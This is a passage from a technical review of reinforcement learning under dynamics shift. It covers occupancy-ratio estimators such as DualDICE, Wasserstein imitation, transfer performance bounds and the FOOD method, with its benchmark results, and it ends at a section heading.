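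They start from a function x(s, a) that minimises

½ E_data[x²] − E_π[x]

For each state-action pair this is ½ μ_data x² − μ_π x, which is smallest at x = μ_π/μ_data. The difficulty is the second average, which runs over visits that nobody has observed. Nachum and colleagues remove it by treating x as a reward. Let g be the corresponding action-value function, with g(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ E[g(s′, a′)], where the policy chooses a′. The recursive form of the visitation distribution, given earlier for states, is known as the Bellman flow equation. For state-action pairs it is

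μ_π(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) [(1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ μ_π(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)]

Here ρ is the start distribution, and the sum runs over all s and a. Multiplying both sides by g(s′, a′), summing and rearranging gives

E_π[x] = (1 − γ) E[g(s₀, a₀)]

The right-hand side needs only starting states and the policy's first actions. The problem is now to minimise over g

½ E_data[(g(s, a) − γ E[g(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ) E[g(s₀, a₀)]

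At the minimum, the expression inside the square is the ratio w.

We can check this on the corridor from the previous section. The recordings come from the reference policy, which leaves with probability 0.1% per step, while the policy of interest leaves with probability 1%. The true ratio is 0.55 for staying and 5.52 for leaving and for everything outside. The corresponding g is 302.25 for staying and 552.26 elsewhere, and its average at the start is 304.75. For staying, the expression inside the square is 302.25 − 0.99 × 304.75 = 0.55, which matches the true ratio. Multiplying the starting average by 1 − γ gives 3.05, the average ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of 2.05.

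In a random environment, one recorded next state is not enough for an unbiased estimate of a squared expectation. Nachum and colleagues therefore add a second function, which the algorithm trains against g and which equals w at the solution. This makes DualDICE an adversarial method as well. Its error bound combines the limits of the function classes, imperfect optimisation, and a term that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded samples. In a small taxi task that matrix algebra can solve exactly, DualDICE did about as well as an earlier temporal-difference method. With neural networks on two control tasks, it was stable, while the earlier method had high variance and learned nothing useful on the harder task.

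PPO-DICE uses the same change of variables to compare successive policies. Touati and colleagues interpret g as the value function of a task whose reward is the discriminator's output.

Later estimators try to make this calculation simpler or more stable:

- *GenDICE* (2020) rewrites the flow equation as a condition on the ratio itself and trains the ratio to satisfy it.
- *Average-DICE* (2025) replaces the adversarial problem with regression. It averages discounted products of action-probability ratios over the recorded visits to each state, which brings back products that can vary widely on long trajectories.
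- *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) first estimates two simpler ratios, comparing starting pairs and next-step pairs with the recorded pairs. Samples exist for both, so an ordinary classifier is enough. The method then keeps these estimates fixed and applies the flow equation repeatedly. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) adopts it because, with unlimited data, each update brings the estimate closer to the solution in a generalised form of KL divergence, with no second function to train. It still requires the data to cover the policy's visits.
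- *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) computes an approximate ratio from representations that a model has already learned, as a product of one vector for the starting pair and one for the visited pair. A new task then needs no further training.

### Why the flow equation fails under a dynamics shift

The next states in target recordings come from the target environment, so DualDICE run on these recordings estimates how often the policy would visit each state-action pair in the target. The transfer penalty instead compares the policy's visits in the source with the recorded visits.

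Daoudi and colleagues reject DualDICE because it assumes that both distributions share the same transition probabilities. For example, if the recordings show long strides on the real robot and the policy always takes long strides, both the policy and the dynamics match the recordings. DualDICE's correct answer is then a ratio of 1 everywhere and a divergence of zero, even though the total variation distance between long strides in the simulator and on the robot is 0.30. The objection also applies to later estimators that take their next states from the recordings.

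A partial repair is possible if the simulator can start from any recorded state. Simulated next states can then replace the recorded ones in the equation for g, which gives the ratio for state-action pairs. For transitions there is another factor:

ν_source/ν_target = (μ_source/μ_target) × (P_source/P_target)

The last factor is the dynamics shift itself, which is unknown. In transfer from a simulator, though, new policy samples are easy to generate, and a classifier can compare simulated and recorded transitions directly, without assuming that they follow the same dynamics.

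### Measuring distances between samples

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) uses the Wasserstein-1 distance instead of a density ratio. Its method, PWIL, needs a measure of distance between state-action pairs but no discriminator.

If an episode has T steps and there are n recorded pairs, each step carries a mass of 1/T and each recorded pair has room for 1/n. At every step, PWIL sends the new mass to the nearest recorded pairs that still have room. The cost c is the amount moved times the distance, and the reward is

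r = 5 exp(−5Tc/√k)

where k is the number of state and action dimensions. If k is 16, a step at distance 0.8 from its match earns 1.8, compared with 5 for an exact match.

This greedy matching can overestimate the distance because it ignores later steps. For example, suppose the recorded positions are 1 and 5, and the policy visits 2 and then 0. Greedy matching pairs 2 with 1 and 0 with 5, for a total distance of 6. The best matching pairs 2 with 5 and 0 with 1, for a total distance of 4. Dadashi and colleagues accept the error because they would only know the best matching at the end of the episode.

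"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compares PWIL with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a more sample-efficient relative of GAIL, on six simulated control tasks. PWIL had better final performance on four, about the same on one and worse on one. PWIL also taught a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration containing only every twentieth transition. The source and target dynamics were the same in these tests. Daoudi and colleagues found that GAIL did as well as PWIL or better when the dynamics differed and there were five target trajectories.

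Wasserstein distance helps most when the policy and the trusted trajectories hardly overlap, as explained earlier. But Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) stress in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that its usefulness depends heavily on the choice of distance between states, which has to reflect what matters in the task. By default, PWIL divides each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. If a joint barely moves in five recordings, a slight movement of that joint will therefore produce a very large distance. Conversely, a state in which a foot has begun to slip may be very close to one in which it has not, though the consequences are quite different.

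Distances between the raw pixels of camera images carry little information about the task. Dadashi and colleagues learn a distance from demonstrations for a door-opening task, and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) measures distance in a learned representation. Zhu and colleagues suggest Gromov-Wasserstein distance when the source and target have different sensors or bodies. It compares the distances within one environment with those within the other.

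Computation time is also a constraint, because exactly matching N samples takes time proportional to N³ log N. An approximation called Sinkhorn iteration takes time proportional to N² per iteration, but it gives a non-zero value even for identical distributions, so an uncorrected penalty keeps changing a policy that already matches. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this offset.

### Errors from having too few trajectories

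Daoudi and colleagues' five target trajectories contain 1,000 transitions in most tasks, and neighbouring transitions are often very similar. A large discriminator can memorise them and reject everything else. The estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence then approaches its maximum of ln 2, even if the true divergence is zero. An accurate estimate requires a flexible discriminator, but that flexibility also lets it memorise a small sample.

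*Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) tested for memorisation by showing a discriminator new trajectories from the same expert. It should have rejected about half of them, and rejecting more is a sign of memorisation. More training data greatly reduced the excess rejections in both games. In the driving game Enduro, a discriminator trained on compact descriptions of 1,024 frames rejected fewer expert samples than one trained on more than 16,000 raw images. Someone with five trajectories could run a similar check by holding out one at a time.

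Small samples also miss rare events. An event that occurs in one run in ten is absent from five independent runs 59% of the time. If the policy reaches an event missing from the data, the ratio to the recorded distribution is undefined there. A neural network still outputs a number, but Chen and colleagues describe this as extrapolation, not estimation. Clipping large ratios stabilises the calculation but adds no information about the missing events. DualDICE avoids the problem by assuming that the data cover every state-action pair the policy visits and that the ratio is bounded.

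When the supports of the two distributions overlap only slightly, telescoping can help. It places intermediate distributions between the two and multiplies the estimated ratios between neighbours, so that a ratio of a million becomes a product of six ratios of ten. The errors also multiply, so if all six estimates are 20% too high, the product is about three times the true value.

Saturation occurs when the discriminator separates the two sets of samples perfectly. Then h is 1 and −ln h is 0 on every policy sample, so the reward gives no information about how to return to the expert's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues note that this often happens early in training, when the learner visits states that the expert never visited. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which discriminators classify poor transitions as expert behaviour with near certainty,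 producing huge rewards and unstable updates. Replacing h with max(h, ε) prevents these huge rewards by limiting GAIL's reward to ln(1/ε), or 4.6 for ε = 0.01, but it does not reduce saturation.

Even with adequate data, alternating updates to the policy and discriminator can be unstable because each change in the policy changes the discriminator's training data. Many earlier papers tried to improve the discriminator, but *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches automatically for a better function to convert the discriminator's output into a reward. The search scores each function by how closely the trained policy's visits match the expert's.

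Zhou, Li and colleagues (*Provable Benefits of Regularization*, 2026) add a KL penalty on the policy and a quadratic penalty on the learned reward. They prove that with K training episodes, N expert trajectories and fixed penalty weights, the regularised imitation error shrinks as 1/K + 1/N, up to constants and possibly logarithmic factors. Ten times as many expert trajectories would therefore cut the second term tenfold, compared with about threefold at a 1/√N rate. With only five trajectories, the constants may still matter more than the rate.

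A discriminator can also learn something true about the trusted behaviour and still not provide a useful reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a tabletop ball game, with several measures to stabilise training, and then varied only the distance between the player's peg and the ball. The discriminator's score for expert-like play fell steadily as the distance grew, which matched a term in the reward used to train the expert. But the scores covered a narrow range, consistent with a weak reward signal, and the discriminator failed as a source of reward for the policy.

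## How much performance can be guaranteed when source and target differ?

Even if the divergence could be measured exactly, a performance guarantee would still require a limit on how much a given divergence can reduce the return. Daoudi and colleagues derive a lower bound on a policy's return in the target environment from its return in the source. This bound is the main theoretical argument for penalising transitions.

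### One policy in two environments

Let J_s and J_t be the returns of the same policy in the source and the target, and let ν_s and ν_t be its transition visitation distributions there. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by ν, so

J_t − J_s = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ r(s, a, s′) [ν_t(s, a, s′) − ν_s(s, a, s′)]

If no reward exceeds Rmax in absolute value, the sum cannot fall below −Rmax Σ |ν_t − ν_s|. Total variation (TV) is half of Σ |ν_t − ν_s|, which gives Proposition 2 of Daoudi and colleagues:

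J_t ≥ J_s − 2Rmax/(1 − γ) × TV(ν_s, ν_t)

This bound holds for any policy and any two sets of dynamics. When γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, but the total variation is multiplied by 200. At a total variation of 0.05, the bound allows a loss of up to 10. At 0.5 or above, the guaranteed minimum return is zero or less, so the bound is uninformative.

When rewards are never negative, the loss term in this bound can be halved. Subtracting Rmax/2 from every reward lowers both returns by the same amount and halves the largest absolute reward, so the factor multiplying the total variation falls from 200 to 100. A policy with a source return of 80 then has a positive guaranteed return for any total variation below 0.8, instead of 0.4.

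For the toy robot, γ is 0.8 and the original factor is 10. Long strides earn 4.0 in the simulator and have a total variation of 0.45 between the two environments, so the bound guarantees a return of −0.5 on the robot, or 1.75 with the smaller factor. Their true return is 2.5. Short steps earn 3.5 in the simulator and have a total variation of 0.30, so the bound guarantees 0.5, or 2.0 with the smaller factor. Their true return is 2.8. The guarantees are loose, but they rank the two gaits correctly.

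### Versions with other divergences

Proposition 1 separates where the policy goes from how the environment responds:

J_t ≥ J_s − 2Rmax/(1 − γ) × (TV(d_s, d_t) + E[TV(P_s(· | s, a), P_t(· | s, a))])

The average is over the policy's visits in the source. One way to derive this from Proposition 2 is to change the dynamics first, with the source's state visits held fixed, and then change the visits. By the triangle inequality, the two changes add up to at least TV(ν_s, ν_t), so Proposition 2 is never the weaker bound. Daoudi and colleagues also prefer it because the last term of Proposition 1 depends on unknown transition probabilities. If the reward depends only on the state and action, that term can be dropped, because the return then depends only on μ, and for a single policy TV(μ_s, μ_t) equals TV(d_s, d_t).

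Pinsker's inequality converts Proposition 2 into a bound in KL divergence, and a similar inequality gives one in Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS). The table applies each version to long strides, whose actual loss from simulator to robot is 1.5.

| Divergence | Largest possible loss | Support condition | Toy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV on transitions | 2Rmax/(1 − γ) × TV | None | 4.5 |
| TV on states, plus dynamics | 2Rmax/(1 − γ) × sum of both terms | None | 6.0 |
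| KL(ν_s ‖ ν_t) | √2 Rmax/(1 − γ) × √KL | The target allows every transition the policy makes in the source | 4.7 |
| JS(ν_s ‖ ν_t) | 4Rmax/(1 − γ) × √JS | Finite spaces, and both distributions give every transition a non-zero probability | 6.5 |

Because of the square roots, guaranteeing a small loss requires a very small divergence. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats.

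The support condition for Jensen-Shannon divergence is very strict. In a deterministic environment each state and action lead to a single next state, so most transitions have probability zero. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound that doesn't need this condition. Each distribution's total variation from the midpoint m is half the total variation between the two, so applying the inequality between each distribution and m gives TV ≤ √(2 JS). This replaces the 4 in the table with 2√2, or about 2.8, and the largest possible loss for long strides becomes 4.6.

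### How small mismatches accumulate

None of these bounds shows how large the divergence between visits will be for a given error in the simulator. Let δ be the largest total variation between the next-state distributions of the two environments, over all states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, a classical result called the simulation lemma limits the difference in return to

γδ/(1 − γ)²

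One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error at one step can affect all later rewards, and the other because there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which an error can occur.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some errors more than once. Once the two state distributions have drifted completely apart, they cannot drift any further. Lobel and Parr therefore track the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With δ at 1%, at least 37% remains after 100 steps. Summing over time gives

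|J_t − J_s| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

| Mismatch per step, δ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The table uses γ = 0.99, so the largest possible return is again 100. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches the bound, so no better bound exists in terms of δ and γ alone. In one environment, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it has probability δ at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. This reduces the expected return as much as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ) would.

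The overlap argument also bounds the total variation between transition visits by δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). When γ is 0.99, this bound reaches 0.5 at a δ of about 1%. A simulator error of one percentage point at every step can therefore make Proposition 2 vacuous.

How much the agent loses depends on how quickly the system recovers. Suppose the leaking agent returns to the rewarding state with probability ½ per step instead of never. With δ at 1%, it then spends 1.9% of its discounted time away and loses 1.9, compared with 49.7% and 49.7 before. A walking robot that regains its balance after a slip is closer to the case with recovery, while one that falls and stays down is closer to the case without it.

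Some bounds use only average mismatches per step. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a bound that combines the average difference in dynamics with the average difference between the learned policy's actions and the recorded ones. Both averages are taken over the recorded policy's visits, which makes them easier to estimate. But the coefficient on the dynamics term is 2Rmax/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 when γ is 0.99 and Rmax is 1, so an average mismatch of 0.5% makes that term as large as the maximum return of 100.

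### Nearly identical dynamics with no transitions in common

The total variation between two different outcomes does not depend on how close they are. Suppose a wheeled robot starts at rest and then travels at exactly 1.00 metres per second in the simulator and exactly 0.99 on the hardware. If the state is its speed and the reward is its new speed, the returns are 100 and 99. The two environments have no transitions in common, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1, which means Proposition 2 guarantees a return of only −100.

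If the speed instead varies randomly around each average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variation between the two speed distributions is only 0.04, though the averages are as far apart as before. When a bound guarantees nothing, the cause can therefore be a lack of noise more than a poor simulator.

*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes (2025)* raises the same problem for learned dynamics models and uses Wasserstein distance instead, because it still distinguishes small errors from large ones.

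Wasserstein distance gives a useful bound when the reward is smooth. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between transitions, then

|J_t − J_s| ≤ L/(1 − γ) × W₁(ν_s, ν_t)

This holds because moving probability a distance x changes the reward it earns by at most Lx. For the wheeled robot, only the new speed matters, so L is 1 and the distance is 0.01. The bound on the loss is 1, which equals the true loss.

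A small error per step guarantees a small Wasserstein distance between visitation distributions only if the dynamics are also smooth. Kong and colleagues assume that γL_p is below 1, where L_p is the largest factor by which one step can magnify the distance between two states. When γ is 0.99, this means a small deviation can grow by at most about 1% per step. Legged robots easily violate this assumption, because a foot that lands a centimetre short of a ledge can cause a fall.

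### What a penalty on recorded trajectories guarantees

The propositions compare one policy with itself in two environments. A practical penalty cannot do this, because nobody has run the new policy in the target yet. The penalty that Daoudi and colleagues use compares the new policy's source transitions with target transitions recorded from an earlier policy, π₀. Let D be the total variation between the two. By the triangle inequality,

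TV(ν_s, ν_t) ≤ D + TV(ν_t, ν_t of π₀)

The last term measures how differently the new policy and π₀ would behave in the target, and the penalty does not include it. A small D limits this term only loosely. Averaged over the recorded states, the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most 2D in total variation. The inequality relating visits to action probabilities, from the discussion of policy updates, then limits the last term to 2D/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, the total bound is 201D, and Proposition 2 guarantees nothing unless D is below about 0.0025. No classifier trained on five trajectories could show that D is that small.

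In the toy robot example, the missing term can reverse the ranking of the gaits. With each gait's own target visits, the bound is 0.5 for short steps and −0.5 for long strides. If the recordings contain only long strides, short steps share no transition with them, so D is 1. The same formula then gives −6.5 for short steps and still −0.5 for long strides, which ranks the worse gait higher.

Even with the correct target visits, the guarantee depends on which policies are available. Write C for 2Rmax/(1 − γ), and suppose π̂ maximises the lower bound J_s − C × TV(ν_s, ν_t). Applying Proposition 2 once in each direction shows that, for every other policy π,

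J_t(π̂) ≥ J_t(π) − 2C × TV(ν_s of π, ν_t of π)

If C is 200 and some policy earns 90 in the target with a total variation of 0.05, then π̂ is guaranteed to earn at least 70. The guarantee is useful only if some good policy behaves nearly the same in both environments. Proposition 2 does not establish that such a policy exists, let alone near the recorded trajectories.

Ordinary training in the source has a comparable guarantee. Lobel and Parr bound how much a policy's value can differ between source and target, and show that the source's optimal policy falls short of the target's by at most twice that bound. With δ at 0.1% and γ at 0.99, the maximum shortfall is about 18. This guarantee requires a small mismatch for every state and action, whereas the guarantee for π̂ needs only one good policy that transfers well. So in principle, a penalty helps most when the simulator is accurate in some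 regions and badly wrong in others.

### How much target data the source can save

Another approach is to keep learning in the target and use the source data to reduce the number of target samples needed. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) study how large this reduction can be in environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The goal is a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Without source data, the best known algorithms need on the order of H³SA/ε² target samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

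Qu and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a source and a target for which it still needs on the order of H³SA/ε² target samples, however much source data it has. The theorem assumes at least three states, three steps and two actions, with ε at most 1/48. For every state and action, the target's next-state probabilities may differ from the source's by a total variation distance of up to α, where α is at least 48ε/H².

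The proof uses a source in which the choice of action has no effect. The agent starts in one of several decision states and leaves with probability 1/H per step. It then moves with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. In the target, one action in each decision state raises the chance of reaching the good state from ½ to ½ + x, with x = 48ε/H. The source is the same whichever actions these are, so source data does not help identify them.

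The agent must therefore find each of these actions by trial and error in the target. Detecting a bias of x in a coin takes on the order of 1/x² tosses, and here each toss takes about H steps. Repeating this for every state and action takes about HSA/x² samples, and substituting for x gives a total on the order of H³SA/ε².

With 10 decision states, four actions, 100 steps and an ε of 0.02, the constants in the proof give about 1.4 million samples, yet the transition probabilities of the two environments differ by less than one in ten thousand. The best policy in this target earns about 18.65 and the worst about 18.30, so any policy trained in the source is already within 2% of the optimum, and the samples serve only to close that gap.

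The theorem applies to any method that learns from source data and target samples, with or without a penalty, so no such method can guarantee near-optimal performance in every similar target from a handful of trajectories. But a penalty is usually meant only to avoid the large losses that come from exploiting a simulator's errors, and the theorem does not rule this out. It also does not show that source data are useless in a typical problem. Its hard targets are chosen according to ε and become more like the source as the required accuracy increases.

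### Shifts that are either absent or large

Qu and colleagues recover a saving by ruling out such subtle differences. They call a shift β-separable if, for every state and action, the next-state distributions in the source and target are either identical or at least β apart in total variation. For example, a robot might move to a building with the same floors but a few new obstacles. They also assume that for every state-action pair, some policy reaches it at some step with probability at least σ.

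Their algorithm, HySRL, has two stages:

1. It explores the target without regard to reward until its estimates of the next-state distributions are accurate to β/4. The source estimates must be equally accurate. If the two estimates for a state and action differ by more than β/2, HySRL marks the pair as shifted. Identical distributions cannot produce a larger gap than β/2, and distributions at least β apart cannot produce a smaller one.
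2. It learns a policy with target data for the shifted pairs and source data for the rest, and favours options whose value is still uncertain.

If B is the number of shifted pairs, HySRL needs on the order of

H³B/ε² + H²S²A/(σβ)²

target samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If the second term would be too large, it discards the source data and learns from the target alone.

Suppose a problem has 10 states, four actions and 100 steps, with ε = 0.01, and two of its 40 state-action pairs are shifted. Ignoring constants, learning from the target alone takes 4 × 10¹¹ samples. With β = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, HySRL takes 3 × 10¹⁰, about 13 times fewer. If some pair is so hard to reach that σ is 0.01, just finding the shifted pairs would take 10¹² samples, more than learning from the target alone.

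In a 16-state gridworld, where the target had three extra states that the agent could not leave, HySRL found the optimal policy after about a million target samples, while the target-only baseline converged more slowly. HySRL still beat the baseline when Qu and colleagues set β to 0.45, although the true value was between 0.05 and 0.4. The source dataset in this test covered every state and action well, which five recorded trajectories would not do.

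### Recent bounds for gradual shifts

Friction, mass and motor strength usually change by degrees, so real shifts are often not separable. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, drop both the separability and the reachability assumptions. In their place they require a known upper limit b on the shift, measured as twice the total variation. With K target episodes and N source trajectories, their method for finding a good policy comes within roughly

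H × min{ √(SA/K), Hb + √(S/(N/C + K/A)) }

of the best possible return. C is a version of the concentrability coefficient from the first section that compares the optimal policy's visits in the target with the recorded policy's visits in the source.

The method calculates two cautious estimates of each action's value and takes the higher one. The first uses only target data. The second pools both datasets and subtracts a penalty for possible dynamics shift. This penalty is proportional to b and to the source's share of the samples, so it shrinks as target data accumulate.

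The second estimate retains an error of about H²b no matter how much source data there are. With 16 states, four actions, 20 steps and b = 0.01, this error is 4 out of a maximum return of 20. Ignoring constants, target data alone do better after about 1,600 episodes. If b is 0.001, this takes 160,000 episodes, so halving the simulator's error b roughly quadruples the number of target episodes needed.

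Wu and colleagues also prove nearly matching lower bounds. Their results and the theorem of Qu and colleagues agree on the order of the threshold. Source data can provide accuracy ε if the shift is below the order of ε/H², and the hard cases in Qu and colleagues' theorem begin at a shift of 48ε/H². Knowing an upper limit on the shift therefore helps only if the limit is small enough for the required accuracy.

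In gridworld tests, methods that used source data without a suitable correction got much worse as the shift grew, while the method of Wu and colleagues continued to outperform learning from the target alone. When the limit b is unknown, the method can estimate it during learning, but its guarantee can then be worse than that of learning from the target alone. It is still an open question whether an algorithm can use source data with an unknown shift and never do worse than target-only learning.

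The problem is harder still without any target data. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can explore only the source and must prepare for the worst target within a given range. This is difficult when some states are rare in the source but common in the target. For example, if reaching a state in the source requires 20 coin tosses in a row to land heads, an agent reaches it about once in a million attempts. He and colleagues measure this difficulty with a quantity called the supremal visitation ratio. They prove that the amount of data needed for learning must grow with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no limit.

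Earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that the environment has fail states, which the agent cannot leave and where it earns no reward. The worst shift then makes failure more likely, as when the toy robot slips and falls more often. Without this assumption, the worst target may instead lead the agent to an unfamiliar state where its choice of action still matters. Using a geometric measure of distance does not solve this either. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning (2026)* gives a guarantee based on Wasserstein distance for simulators trained against policies that exploit their errors, but it holds only if the training data cover the states those policies visit.

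## Does a penalty built from a few target trajectories improve transfer?

A few target trajectories cannot guarantee near-optimal performance, but they may stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors. Daoudi and colleagues tested this with Few-shOt Off Dynamics (FOOD), which trains a policy in the source, records a few runs in the target, and trains again in the source with an extra reward for staying close to those runs. Across eight simulated tasks, the state-action version of FOOD closed a median of 37% of the gap between training in the source and training in the target. Some version of FOOD had the highest return on six tasks. On the other two, a much simpler method that adds random noise to the actions did clearly better.

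### The algorithm

FOOD combines an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an imitation learning algorithm that turns recorded trajectories into a reward. In the main experiments, the imitation algorithm is GAIL, the discriminator method described earlier. The reinforcement learning algorithm is PPO, except on a pendulum task that uses A2C, a simpler actor-critic method. The procedure is:

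1. Train a policy in the source with the task reward alone, until it stops improving.
2. Run this policy in the target and add the recorded trajectories to a dataset.
3. Return to the source, run the current policy, and train a discriminator to distinguish its transitions from the recorded ones. The imitation reward is −ln h, where h is the estimated probability that a transition came from the source.
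4. Learn one value function for the task reward and another for the imitation reward. Use them to calculate two advantages for each action, A and A_imit.
5. Update the policy to favour actions with a high A + αA_imit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until training ends. If more target runs are affordable, go back to step 2 with the new policy.

The simulator can be a black box, because FOOD works without adjusting the simulator's friction, mass or other parameters. Each return to step 2 carries some risk, so in the usual procedure experts check the policy before it runs in the target environment.

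Daoudi and colleagues go through step 2 only once in their experiments. They record five target trajectories and then train for 5,000 epochs, each with eight new source trajectories, so the policy learns from 40,000 source trajectories and five target trajectories. In each epoch, the discriminator trains on 1,000 source transitions and 1,000 target transitions. With a target dataset of 1,000 transitions, it therefore trains on the same target data about 5,000 times, while the source samples keep changing. This makes the memorisation described earlier more likely, although the size of the discriminator network made little difference to the results.

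### Where the method departs from its theory

The bound behind FOOD compares the same policy across the two environments, but the penalty uses recordings of an older policy.

Recording again with the new policy may not solve this, because the loop can get stuck, as the toy robot shows. When the recordings contain only long strides, long strides score higher at every penalty weight, so the next round records them again. If the first recordings had contained short steps instead, and the penalty were α times the total variation between transitions, long strides would have scored 4.0 − α and short steps 3.5 − 0.30α. Short steps would then have won at any weight above 0.71. Since training in the source produces long strides, the loop starts with the wrong gait and keeps it. A penalty that compared each gait with its own target runs would favour short steps at any weight above 3.3, but calculating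 it would require target runs of both gaits.

Later rounds also add to the dataset without replacing the earlier data. Even if the policy converges, the discriminator still compares it with a mixture of its own runs and those of earlier policies.

FOOD also departs from the bound by treating the penalty weight as a setting to tune, whereas the bound sets it at 2Rmax/(1 − γ) for total variation. PPO rescales advantages to a standard size, so a weight of 1 gives the task and imitation rewards roughly equal influence, whatever their units. If an implementation rescales the two separately, the imitation reward keeps this influence even when the policy nearly matches the recordings and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

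The preprint's formula for the policy update also has a sign error. It subtracts α times the imitation advantage, but should add it, as step 5 above does, because Daoudi and colleagues define the imitation reward so that maximising it minimises the divergence. Suppose an action that exploits the simulator has a task advantage of 1 and an imitation advantage of −1.5. With α = 1, subtracting gives 2.5, so the policy takes the action more often, whereas adding gives −0.5, so the policy takes it less often.

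The minus sign is probably left over from the theoretical objective, where it stands in front of a divergence. A plus sign also fits the fact that a very large weight makes the policy imitate the target trajectories, since a minus sign would drive the policy away from them.

### Discarding the bad runs

Daoudi and colleagues removed poor target trajectories, as mentioned in the first section, for both FOOD and the other methods that use target data. This filtering can have a large effect.

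Suppose the toy robot's policy picks a gait at the start of each ten-step run, choosing long strides 80% of the time and short steps 20%. On the real robot, 25% of long-stride runs and 67% of short-step runs finish without a fall. If the engineers discard every run with a fall, short steps make up 40% of the remaining runs, so filtering doubles the better gait's share before any training.

The filter also makes the target look safer than it is. A slipping robot falls with probability 3/8, but none of the slips in the remaining runs leads to a fall. The discriminator therefore classifies recovering from a slip, but not falling, as typical of the target. Filtering avoids the earlier problem of the imitation reward encouraging the policy to copy recorded falls. But the recordings no longer represent the old policy's behaviour in the target, so the penalty no longer estimates the divergence in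 the theory.

Some of FOOD's improvement may therefore come from choosing good runs rather than from the penalty. The main comparison omits the average return of the retained trajectories, which would help separate the two effects.

### Eight tasks and four kinds of competitor

The tasks are a pendulum under stronger gravity, three versions of a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, two of the four-legged Ant and two of the four-legged Minitaur. The target environments are changed in the ways described in the first section, such as a heavier body, more friction or a disabled joint. Daoudi and colleagues count their five target trajectories as 500 data points for the pendulum and 1,000 for the other tasks. Five complete pendulum runs would contain 2,500 time steps, so the researchers presumably either kept a fraction of the transitions or reported the count for a single run.

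They compare FOOD with four kinds of alternative:

- Policies trained only in the source or only in the target provide reference points. The target-trained policy has unlimited access to the target, which none of the other methods has.
- Action noise adds Gaussian noise to the policy's actions during source training, so that the policy learns to cope with disturbances. It uses no target trajectories.
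- Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) learns from the target recordings alone, without the simulator.
- Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC) adjusts the reward according to how much more likely each transition is in the target than in the source.

Daoudi and colleagues left a fifth method, H2O, out of their main comparison. H2O combines CQL with DARC's classifiers, and it did poorly on two of the three tasks where they tried it. They expected this because H2O was designed for much larger target datasets.

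FOOD and DARC each had eight random seeds, and the other methods had four. To make the tasks comparable, Daoudi and colleagues normalise each method's target return:

(J_t(method) − J_t(source-trained)) / (J_t(target-trained) − J_t(source-trained))

A score of 0 means performance equal to the source-trained policy's, and a score of 1 means performance equal to the target-trained policy's. The scores for individual tasks in the table are calculated from the published average returns, and the last row gives the published medians. The three FOOD columns use penalties on state-action pairs (μ), states (d) and transitions (ν).

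| Task | CQL | Action noise | DARC | FOOD, μ | FOOD, d | FOOD, ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, stronger gravity | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.99 | −0.17 | 0.95 | −0.23 |
| HalfCheetah, broken joint | −0.41 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah, heavier body | −0.51 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, more friction | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Ant, broken joint | −4.41 | −2.25 | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
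| Ant, broken leg | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Minitaur, broken joint | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Minitaur, realistic motor | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.31 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Published median | −0.32 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

DARC's returns actually give a median of 0.07 instead of 0.04, which makes no difference to the ranking.

### What the scores show

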